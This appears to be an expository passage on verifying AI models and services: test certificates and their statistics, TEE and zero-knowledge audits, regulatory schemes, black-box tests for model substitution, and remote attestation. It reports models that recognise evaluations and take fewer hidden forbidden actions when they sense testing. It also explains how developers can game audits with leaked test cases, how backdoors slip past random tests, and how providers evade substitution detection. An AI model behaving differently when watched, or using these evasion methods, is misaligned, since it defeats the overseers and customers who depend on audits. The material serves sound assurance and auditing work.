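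Comparing models' weights can sometimes establish a model's parentage without any records. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of 21 open models in pairs and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The insurer could use a test like this to check whether a supposedly new translation model is a modified copy of an old one. The test requires the weights of both models, and it shows only whether they are related, not what data either was trained on.

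Models trained before anyone kept these records are the hardest case. A developer can sign an old model's files and write an AIBOM from memory, but they can't produce checkpoints they never saved or prove that they committed to a random seed in advance. They could train a replacement and record everything, but few would pay to retrain a large model just to satisfy a cautious customer.

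## Certifying what a model or tool was tested for

The developer of the translation model may never disclose its training data, but testing can still show the insurer how well the model translates hospital letters. An agent can't run a proper test in the middle of a claim, so it would have to rely on a certificate from an assessor who ran one earlier.

### What a useful certificate contains

A certificate with only the words "version 4.2, approved for medical translation" wouldn't help the insurer much. Besides lacking a digest, it wouldn't show whether the assessor had tried three letters or three thousand. A better certificate might look like this:

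| Entry | Draft certificate for the translation tool |
|---|---|
| Tool | Version 4.2, digest beginning 2cf24dba |
| Model | The third company's model, digest beginning ba7816bf |
| Settings | Portuguese to English, with a digest of the standing instructions |
| Requirement | No error that reverses, omits or invents a diagnosis, medicine, dose or date |
| Test | 300 typed discharge letters from 2025, drawn at random from 40 hospitals in Portugal, with a digest of the set |
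| Marking | Two medical translators working separately, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Result | No failures in 300 letters |
| Not tested | Handwriting, Brazilian letters, text written to mislead the model, whether the company keeps copies |
| Assessor | Name and public key; the translation company paid the fee |
| Dates | Model fixed 9 March 2026, letters drawn 10 March, issued 20 March, expires 20 March 2027 |
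| Void if | Any digest of the tool, model or instructions changes, the assessor withdraws the certificate, or the developer turns out to have seen the letters early |

The assessor signs the whole record, which covers the model and its settings as well as the tool's code, because the translation company could switch to a cheaper model without changing its code. The "not tested" entry matters nearly as much as the result. Without it, a claims handler might assume that a tool certified for medical translation can read a doctor's handwriting.

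The expiry date is a guess about how long hospital letters will keep resembling the ones in the test. The events that void the certificate are more useful, because software can check some of them. If the company releases version 4.3 in April, the certificate doesn't cover it, even though the expiry date is eleven months away. For a tool on the company's own servers, the insurer also needs evidence from the hardware that the listed versions are running.

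### What 300 clean letters show

A tool that sometimes mistranslates letters can still translate 300 of them without a failure. If it fails on 1 letter in 100, its chance of translating 300 independent letters correctly is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A tool that fails more often would be even less likely to pass. So if a tool does pass, the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent.

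The assessor finds the limit for any number of trials n by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p. For large n, the limit is approximately 3/n.

| Letters without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in 10,000 calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The insurer could therefore send 10,000 letters through a tool with a perfect test record and get about 100 serious mistranslations, or none, because the test can't distinguish an excellent tool from a fairly good one. A tool that fails once in 1,000 letters would pass about 74 per cent of the time. If the assessor had found one failure among the 300 letters, the limit would have risen to about 1.6 per cent.

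The calculation assumes that the letters are independent. If each hospital uses one template, and the tool's mistakes depend mostly on the template, then 300 letters from 10 hospitals are closer to 10 trials than to 300. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Even with the 40 hospitals in the draft certificate, the rate could be as high as about 7 per cent.

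It also assumes that later letters resemble the tested ones. If Portuguese hospitals adopt a new discharge form in June, the March test is weak evidence about letters in October.

The calculation doesn't hold when an adversary chooses the letters. A claimant who discovers that the tool skips footnotes can put an earlier illness in a footnote every time. The tool would fail on all of those letters, even though its average error rate on ordinary letters stayed well under 1 per cent. The test would probably miss a backdoor too, because 300 random letters will almost certainly not contain its trigger.

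### When the developer has seen the test

The developer may also be the adversary. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer who sees the test cases first can build a model that passes the test and fails almost everywhere else. Most of the work uses decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The running example is an insurance company that wants to refuse claims but has to pass an accuracy audit.

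The company puts the auditor's cases into its training data with the correct answers. It also adds near copies of each case, marked "refuse". If the audit includes a valid claim for 1,000 euros, the company adds claims for 999 and 1,001 euros and marks both for refusal. Ordinary training then teaches the model to pay the exact claims in the audit and refuse nearly everything else.

In one experiment, a model trained on the audit cases scored over 99 per cent on the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh cases from the same population. A proof of training wouldn't expose this cheating, because the company did train the model on that data. A standard statistical comparison of the training and audit data didn't expose it either, since the company could add extra copies of the audit cases until the two sets looked alike. The attack also worked when the company knew only part of the audit.

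Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptography and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of these schemes let auditors use public test data. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. A dishonest translation company would probably use a simpler method, such as training its model on leaked test letters.

To remedy this, the developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model without revealing it. The assessor then draws fresh cases, and the developer proves how the committed model performs on them. Suppose the assessor wants an error rate of no more than 5 per cent and tests 10,000 cases. It can pass any model that gets up to 7 per cent of them wrong, which allows 2 percentage points for bad luck in the draw. A model with a true error rate above 9 per cent would then pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. Testing 40,000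 cases would halve both margins, lowering the 7 per cent limit to 6 per cent and the 9 per cent figure to 7 per cent.

The assessor can't safely reuse letters that the developer saw during the audit. Fresh letters are expensive because two medical translators have to mark each one, but without them, meeting the 1 per cent limit is very little evidence that the model works. The draft certificate lists the dates on which the company froze the model and the assessor drew the letters, so that a reader can check which happened first.

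Some certificates need more than the right order. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. A developer can weaken this protection for one patient by repeating the same letter many times in the training data. Luck and colleagues say their remedy doesn't carry over to certificates for differential privacy, because the developer chooses the training data.

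### Checking a result without the weights

A developer may refuse to hand over its weights, and an assessor may want to keep its letters secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates running code and can report which program it has loaded. The audit has four steps:

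1. Both sides check that the protected machine has loaded the program they agreed on.
2. The developer sends the model and the assessor sends the test, both encrypted.
3. The machine decrypts them, runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the digests of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a transparency log.

A customer can later ask for answers that come with a similar statement, which shows that the audited model produced them.

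Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The compressed model got 51.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, while the uncompressed model on a graphics processor got 58.9 per cent. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text each setup could take in. Their design lets a developer offer an audit of the compressed copy as an approximation of the full model. The 7.5-point gap is a good reason for a certificate to list the copy that the assessor tested.

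The protected machine handled 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, against 202 on the graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that ratio matches their price for an ordinary processor with no protection. They expect graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

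Even at 48 times the price, the test would cost only about $26 if each of the 300 letters takes 1,500 tokens to read and translate, though it would run for nearly three days. The larger problem for translation is that a program inside the protected machine has to mark the answers. Medical translators can't mark them, because they would need to see the translations and this design releases only the overall result. Both sides also have to trust the maker of the hardware.

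A zero-knowledge proof of the result removes the need to trust the hardware maker, but it takes far more computation. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, produced such proofs for several small models. Their language model had only 250,000 parameters, and each generated token took 2,781 seconds to prove. Proving a 1,000-token translation one token at a time would have taken 32 days.

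Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, reduce the work by having the model score an existing text, so that nobody has to prove the generation of each new word. The score is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. If the correct next word had a probability of 0.9, its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. The assessor could add a correct English translation after the Portuguese letter and ask the developer to prove the loss on the English words. The developer commits to the model before seeing the letter, as Luck and colleagues recommend.

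| Scheme | Largest language model | Reported cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | The weights |
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | The weights and the test |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per 512-token text | The weights |

For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues report that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. They timed the model's operations separately, on made-up numbers, and added up the times, so nobody has yet timed a complete proof. The figures are also for texts of 512 tokens, and a four-page letter is much longer. The operation that needs the most computation compares every token with the others, so a text four times as long needs about 16 times as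 much of that work.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee a safe translation. A model could give a low probability to "no" in "no history of seizures" and a high probability to the other words. The average loss would still be low, but the model might leave out "no" when it wrote its own translation.

All of these methods can show that somebody ran the test honestly, but they can't show that it was a good test.

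### What existing schemes certify

The certificates that companies can get today, or will soon have to get, mostly cover things other than what a model or tool was tested for. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, applies to a company's management system for AI. An auditor checks how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. A well-run company could therefore be certified even if it sells a translation tool that works poorly. Certificates usually last three years, with annual checks.

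The EU's AI Act comes closer to certifying a product. Before selling a system the Act classes as high-risk, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, suppliers do this themselves. An outside body must assess some systems, including certain biometric ones, and its certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

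The Act also requires the supplier to sign a "machine readable" declaration of conformity. The declaration must identify the system clearly, but it doesn't have to contain a digest. If the supplier includes one anyway, the insurer's software could compare it with the running version. A tool that only translates letters probably isn't on the high-risk list, though, so the insurer may never receive a declaration for it.

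An Illinois law, SB 315, will require some AI developers to have their safety practices audited. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law covers developers of the most advanced models. Those that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

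The Illinois auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. An audit is better evidence than a developer's own word, but the law addresses catastrophic risk, not a model's performance in a field such as Portuguese medicine. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it substantially modifies a model, but the audit is only annual, so several versions could appear between audits. The law also has rules on keeping and publishing audit results, though the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) doesn't mention a machine-readable format.

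California legislated on assessors when AB 1405, titled "auditors: registration", became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an April 2025 version that would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards. By July 2025 the bill also let the public report misconduct by auditors, and the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The title then said "enrollment" instead of "registration", so other details may also have changed before the bill passed.

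| Scheme | What it covers | Can software use it to check a component? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | No, it has no link to a model's files |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | Partly, if the supplier adds a digest to the declaration |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance and controls | Apparently not |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | At most it could confirm that an auditor is registered |

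None of them would produce the draft certificate for the translation tool. The insurer or its industry association would have to commission one.

### Updates and paid assessors

Software companies often release updates faster than anyone could mark 300 letters by hand. If the translation company releases a version every week, its certificate is out of date within a week. The company could keep version 4.2 running for customers who need certification. It could also rerun software-marked tests at every release and bring back the human markers when those scores change. Either would help, though software that marks by comparing texts may not notice a missing "no". The objection is largely right about services that change every few days, and certificates work better for components that somebody is willing to keep unchanged.

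Another objection is that developers usually choose and pay their assessors. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to screen for conflicts of interest. A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments to AB 1405 that would have further restricted people from moving between auditors and the companies they audit. It also notes a software industry group's complaint that audits are costly. These rules may discourage corrupt assessors, but a developer can mislead customers even when its assessor is honest.

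A tool that fails on 1 per cent of letters has about a 5 per cent chance of passing one 300-letter test. If its developer pays for 20 separate tests, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result. The developer can then publish that certificate and withhold the other 19 results. The 95 per cent confidence stated on the certificate is then misleading, even though each assessor did the job properly. To prevent this, assessors could record each test in a transparency log before running it and publish every result.

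### Faulty questions and models that recognise a test

Many tests contain mistakes. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked questions from a widely used multiple-choice benchmark and estimated that 6.49 per cent had errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions they examined had errors. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same benchmark in their protected machine, which would sign a score even if the answer key were wrong.

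An error rate of 6.49 per cent matters a lot for a claim of no failures in 300, because it would mean about 19 badly marked letters. It may not matter much when comparing a model that scores 50 per cent with one that scores 90. Having two translators mark each letter separately should catch most of these errors. If someone later finds a bad question, the assessor can use the digest of the test set to identify every certificate that relied on it.

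A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when they were more aware of being tested. A good result on that kind of test may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in real use.

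The insurer has a fairly good reply, because a test letter can look exactly like a real one. If the assessor mixed its letters in with ordinary requests, the model would have little evidence of which ones were tests. Privacy rules make this harder, since the assessor has to remove patients' names, and a letter about "Patient X" looks like a test. Realistic invented names would be better. The translation company itself could still recognise the assessor's account and send the assessor's letters to a better model, much as Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests.

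This reply is weaker for rare and dangerous behaviour. To find out whether an agent would steal a password, an assessor has to invent a situation in which it could, and invented situations are often easy to recognise.

### A catalogue of certified parts

Small pieces of ordinary software are much easier to certify than a translator. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, proposes a catalogue of reusable software parts that people have reviewed, and would restrict AI agents to building programs from it. Each part would go through four stages:

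1. Automated checks confirm the part's build record and look at its dependencies.
2. Human reviewers examine sensitive code and consider how someone might abuse it.
3. Testers run the part in an isolated environment to see whether it behaves as expected.
4. The catalogue publishes the part with an assurance level.

The catalogue would also publish a machine-readable record containing the build record, the permissions the part needs, the assurance level, a digest covering all its dependencies, and an interface contract. The contract sets out what the part accepts, what it returns and what must always be true of the result.

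That contract makes this form of certification narrower and stronger. For example, the contract for a part that converts Portuguese dates into a standard format could require a valid date for every valid input and an error for anything else. An assessor could test every day from 1900 to 2100, about 73,000 dates, and would not need to estimate a failure rate for those inputs. But nobody can write a similar contract for a faithful translation of a psychiatric history.

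Microsoft's Azure Verified Modules, a curated set of parts for setting up cloud services, suggest that a company can run such a catalogue. Enyedi's version is still a design, and some of its claims seem too strong, such as the claim that isolated testing would have kept out the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that nearly 30,000 Linux packages depend on. The attacker hid the code in test files and aimed it at one remote-login program, so a tester who ran the library on its own might have seen nothing unusual. Review by several people would have had a better chance of catching it, since the attacker had spent a long time gaining enough trust to become a maintainer.

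Enyedi points out that full mathematical proof is too expensive for most software, which is why the proposal relies on human review and several levels of assurance. People review code slowly, so an agent that needs a part nobody has certified would have to wait or do without. The insurer could reasonably accept that for date conversion, where one good part will serve for years.

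## Testing from outside which model is answering

The draft certificate for the translation tool covers one particular model, but the insurer can't see which model translates a letter in October. The translation company sends the text to the third company's model through an API, a connection that accepts requests and returns answers. Neither the insurer nor the translation company receives the model's weights, so neither has a file to hash or a signature to check. The third company, the model's provider, can save money by compressing the model or passing some requests to a cheaper one, while still charging for the advertised model. It may also alter the model by accident, for example through a wrong setting.

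Customers can see the model's answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, but a few hundred answers form a pattern that differs between models.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, such as openly published weights running on the auditor's own computer, and sends the same prompts to the copy and to the service. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the copy gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the service. The auditor then tries to reject the null hypothesis that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt and answer.

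The auditor then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. Gao and colleagues had the most success with a simple measure of similarity, the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. From this they calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the copy's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

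Suppose the auditor sends one Portuguese phrase twice to both the copy and the service. The copy returns "no seizures" both times, and the service returns "no fits" both times. Answers from the same source match in both words, while answers from different sources match only in "no", so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both had always returned "no seizures", the distance would have been 0.

Two samples from the same model will also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the auditor pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the distances from the random splits, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

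With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting models that were compressed or that added a hidden statistical watermark to their text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per service. The answers from 11 services differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Some differed more than an entirely different model's answers would have.

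### How a provider can evade detection

In April 2025 Cai and colleagues compared methods a customer might use to detect that a provider has substituted a different model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) recount in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a provider could escape detection by compressing the model, substituting another at random, or treating benchmark questions differently from ordinary ones.

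| Method | How it works | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | The auditor believes the answer | Couldn't distinguish sizes, versions or compressed copies |
| Text classifier | A program learns each model's style | Missed compressed copies |
| Benchmark scores | The auditor compares marks on known questions | A provider can send those questions to the real model |
| Comparing sets of answers | The MMD test | Withstood some kinds of evasion but not others |
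| Log probabilities | The auditor compares the probabilities given to each token | Stronger, where the service reveals them |

Random substitution is hard to detect with the MMD test because the distance is squared. If the service in the toy example returned "no fits" only 10 per cent of the time, the expected distance would fall from 2 to 0.02, which the auditor could easily mistake for chance.

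### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

The MMD test also sends the same prompt about ten times, which a provider could notice. In June 2025 Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that sends each prompt only once and works with ordinary user requests:

1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the service, once each.
2. It runs each prompt 100 times on the trusted copy.
3. It scores every answer by looking up each token in the copy's list of likely next tokens. The likeliest has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks.
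4. For each prompt, it finds the fraction of the copy's answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. It checks whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model as the copy, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the copy's answers, so the fractions spread evenly. A different model will often choose tokens low on the copy's list, so the fractions cluster near 1.

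To measure the bunching, the auditor sorts the n fractions from the smallest, r₁, to the largest, rₙ, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With four prompts, fractions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ω² is only 0.02. Fractions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give an ω² of 0.61. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when ω² is above about 0.46, which happens 5 per cent of the time with an honest service.

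An audit needs 100 paid requests and 10,000 answers from the reference copy, which Zhu and colleagues limited to 30 tokens each. They measured the test's power by varying the share of requests sent to a substitute from none to all and averaging the detection rate over that range. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of the model, the average was 0.39 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 0.59 for Mistral 7B and 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B. The MMD test averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 with the same number of requests. The chance of catching a provider that diverts only a tenth of its traffic is lower than these averages.

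Neither test was useful for detecting 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The new test scored 0.05 on both, which is what a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would score if it detected nothing. That may not matter much to the insurer if the 8-bit copies translate just as well, but the test can't establish that they do.

When Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on live services, both flagged Llama at two providers. Their results differed for Mistral on Hugging Face, which the MMD test flagged every time because each answer was missing a space at the start, which shifted every later character. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21 per cent of trials.

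### Why 60 queries are too few

If a provider sends 5 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that n requests all reach the real one is 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent at 59 requests, so an auditor who sends about 60 has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one answer from the cheaper model. The auditor still has to tell that answer apart from the others.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a formula for this. They call an answer a "tell" if it would be unusual for the claimed model. If a share α of genuine answers are tells, a share q of the substitute's answers are tells, and the provider diverts a share ε of requests, then:

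share of tells = (1 − ε)α + εq

Say 1 per cent of genuine answers and 30 per cent of the substitute's answers are tells. With 5 per cent of requests diverted, the overall share rises from 1 per cent to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 per cent. The auditor can't raise an alarm at the first tell, because an honest service has a 45 per cent chance of producing one in 60 answers. Keeping false alarms below 5 per cent requires a higher limit:

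| Queries | Tells expected from an honest service | Tells expected with 5% diverted | Tells needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 | 18% |
| 300 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 60% |
| 900 | 9 | 22 | 15 | 95% |

The auditor needs about 900 queries, 15 times as many as first calculated. If the substitute were a closer match, so that only 5 per cent of its answers were tells, the auditor would need roughly 30,000.

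Zhang, Zhang and Qin reduce the number of requests needed by asking for coin flips and random digits, because each model's "random" choices have their own biases. When 30 per cent of requests were diverted to another model, their test detected it 85 per cent of the time on average, with 1.7 per cent false alarms, but only for pairs of models that were different enough. A dishonest provider would also recognise a request for coin flips as a test much more easily than a request involving a hospital letter.

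### Allowing for honest differences

Two honest providers can run the same model with different settings. One may use a different temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or penalise repeated words. A test that compares both providers with a single trusted copy of the model may wrongly flag one of them as running a different model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm, try to separate these differences from substitution. A change in settings tends to shift all of a service's answers together, while a partial substitution adds a few answers that remain odd under any settings. For each answer they add up how improbable its tokens were according to the trusted copy, and compare the total with what they would expect:

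z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. If an answer's expected total surprisal is 20, with a standard deviation of 5, and its actual total is 38, its z score is 3.6 because the total is 3.6 standard deviations above the expected one. The auditor finds the temperature that brings the batch's z scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if that count is higher than it would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

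Mei and colleagues tested this on real answers from services offering Qwen3.8-27B and a Gemma 4 model. These are the detection rates for Qwen with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Model secretly answering some requests | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
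| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took up to eight minutes on one graphics processor. So a customer can now cheaply catch a provider that diverts a tenth of its requests to a clearly different model, if the claimed model's weights are public. A switch to the previous release of the same model is much harder to detect, and customers might not notice it without an audit.

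The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of the 26 services that Mei and colleagues treated as honest. They classified the services from published information and a short probe, so they couldn't be certain that all 26 were honest. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the list of configurations that the test accepts as legitimate. When they left penalties for repeated words off the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9 per cent of audits with short answers.

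Mei and colleagues report that the Rank-based Uniformity Test and the MMD test never detected a 10 per cent diversion under the same allowances. However, they had adapted both tests themselves, and a limit wide enough to accept every honest configuration puts a test designed around one trusted copy at a disadvantage. This comparison is better read as evidence that a customer who doesn't know the provider's settings should expect much less from the older tests than their original results suggest.

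### Audits of commercial services

Some of the clearest evidence of substitution comes from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries the developers don't serve. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025 they audited three of them, covering 24 combinations of seller and model.

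Their main test was a fingerprint, which compares a service's answers to selected questions with those of known models and picks the closest match. Eleven of the 24 failed. One seller charged 9 per cent more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A service's price did not indicate how far its accuracy fell below that of the official service.

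Fingerprinting can correctly detect that a model has changed but misidentify its replacement. It matched the "GPT-5" offered by two sellers to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their "GPT-5" scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service in a mathematics competition. A model that small should have scored far lower, so either the match was wrong or the sellers were using different models for different requests.

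Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three sellers, so an insurer that checked only the model's identity would have approved them all. But its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from about 84 per cent to 37 per cent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the sellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

They also tested their methods on services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was answering. The fingerprint missed 5 per cent of substitutions and the MMD test missed 18.67 per cent.

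Audits can differ widely on what counts as the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14, because of differences in compression and in the low-level software that does the calculations. Mei and colleagues designed their test to tolerate many such differences, and it passed services using 4-bit weights when the answers were short. A customer has to decide beforehand whether a compressed copy is acceptable. The draft certificate doesn't allow one, since any change in the model's digest voids the certificate.

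An alarm also doesn't establish fraud. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that text alone can't show which part of a service changed or whether anyone intended the change.

### When there is nothing to compare with

All the tests need something to compare the service with, and nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy of a closed model. An auditor testing a reseller can use the developer's official API instead. *KBF* (2026) tests resellers this way, with questions at the edge of what a model knows, and reports detecting all 155 substitutions it tried without rejecting any of 16 genuine services. This method doesn't help a customer who suspects the official API itself. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes examining the summaries of reasoning that some services provide, which at least gives the auditor more to examine than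 the final answers.

Even an open model may have no official service to compare other providers against. In that case, *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares providers, uses the highest-fidelity uncompressed service in its catalogue as the reference and marks the result as second-tier. If that reference is wrong, an honest provider will appear to deviate.

A customer without a trusted copy can compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. The translation company could save a set of answers in March and repeat the prompts in October. This would reveal a change, but developers often update their models openly and for good reasons. If the third company released a new version every two weeks, the test would flag each one, and the customer would need to collect new reference answers each time without knowing whether they came from the right model.

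Hidden instructions also cause false alarms. One provider in Mei and colleagues' study says it adds its own system prompt, and their test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. The insurer would have this problem with its translation tool, because the translation company presumably puts instructions about medical terms before every letter. The insurer's trusted copy would need the same instructions. The translation company knows them and deals directly with the model's provider, so it is much better placed to run the test.

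Sampling can miss rare differences between models, just as 300 correctly translated letters can't rule out an occasional mistranslation. As with certification tests, a provider could also reserve the real model for the auditor's account or start substituting another model the day after the audit. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. A provider might also divert only a small share of requests to another model, which Cai and colleagues consider a reason to rely on trusted hardware instead, according to Zhang, Zhang and Qin.

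These tests cannot detect a backdoor in the original weights, however many queries the auditor sends, because the trusted copy would contain the same backdoor and its answers would match the service's.

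## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of a running model

An auditor who can only read a service's answers may need hundreds of them to notice a substituted model, and the answers won't show whether the operator keeps copies of the letters. The operator could instead run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor like the one Schnabl and colleagues used for their audits. The insurer could then use remote attestation, in which a distant machine proves what software it has loaded.

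### Who does what

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in remote attestation. In one of its examples, which is close to the insurer's case, a healthcare system might refuse to send patients' records to a machine if it can't confirm that the machine is in a good state.

| Role | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|
| Attester | The translation company's server |
| Verifier | Software that judges the server's report, run by the insurer or a firm it trusts |
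| Relying party | The insurer's claims agent |
| Endorser | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Whoever publishes the digests of approved software |

The procedure has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
2. The server collects the measurements it took as it started. Permanent code in the machine computed a digest of the first program before running it, that program did the same for the operating system, and so on up to the translation tool.
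3. The processor signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce, using a private key protected by the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the approved values.
5. The claims agent receives the result and decides whether to send the letter.

The nonce stops the server from reusing an old report, but the measurements in a new report may still be weeks old, because the server took them when it started. A timestamp wouldn't necessarily be better, since many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own.

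Processors often keep the measurements in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. In a toy version, the processor multiplies the register by 10, adds the next program's digest, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the digests are 4, 7 and 2, the register goes from 0 to 4, then 47, then 84. If somebody replaces the second program with one whose digest is 8, the register ends at 94. The bad program can't overwrite that with 84, though in this toy version it could reach 84 by adding a digest of 17. Real processors use cryptographic digests, and nobody knows how to find a value that would restore the register this way.

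RFC 9334 describes an architecture but doesn't specify a format, so two products can both follow it without being able to read each other's reports. The security company OPAQUE (2026) and several chip makers announced a common format, TRACE, in August.

### What to measure when the component is a model

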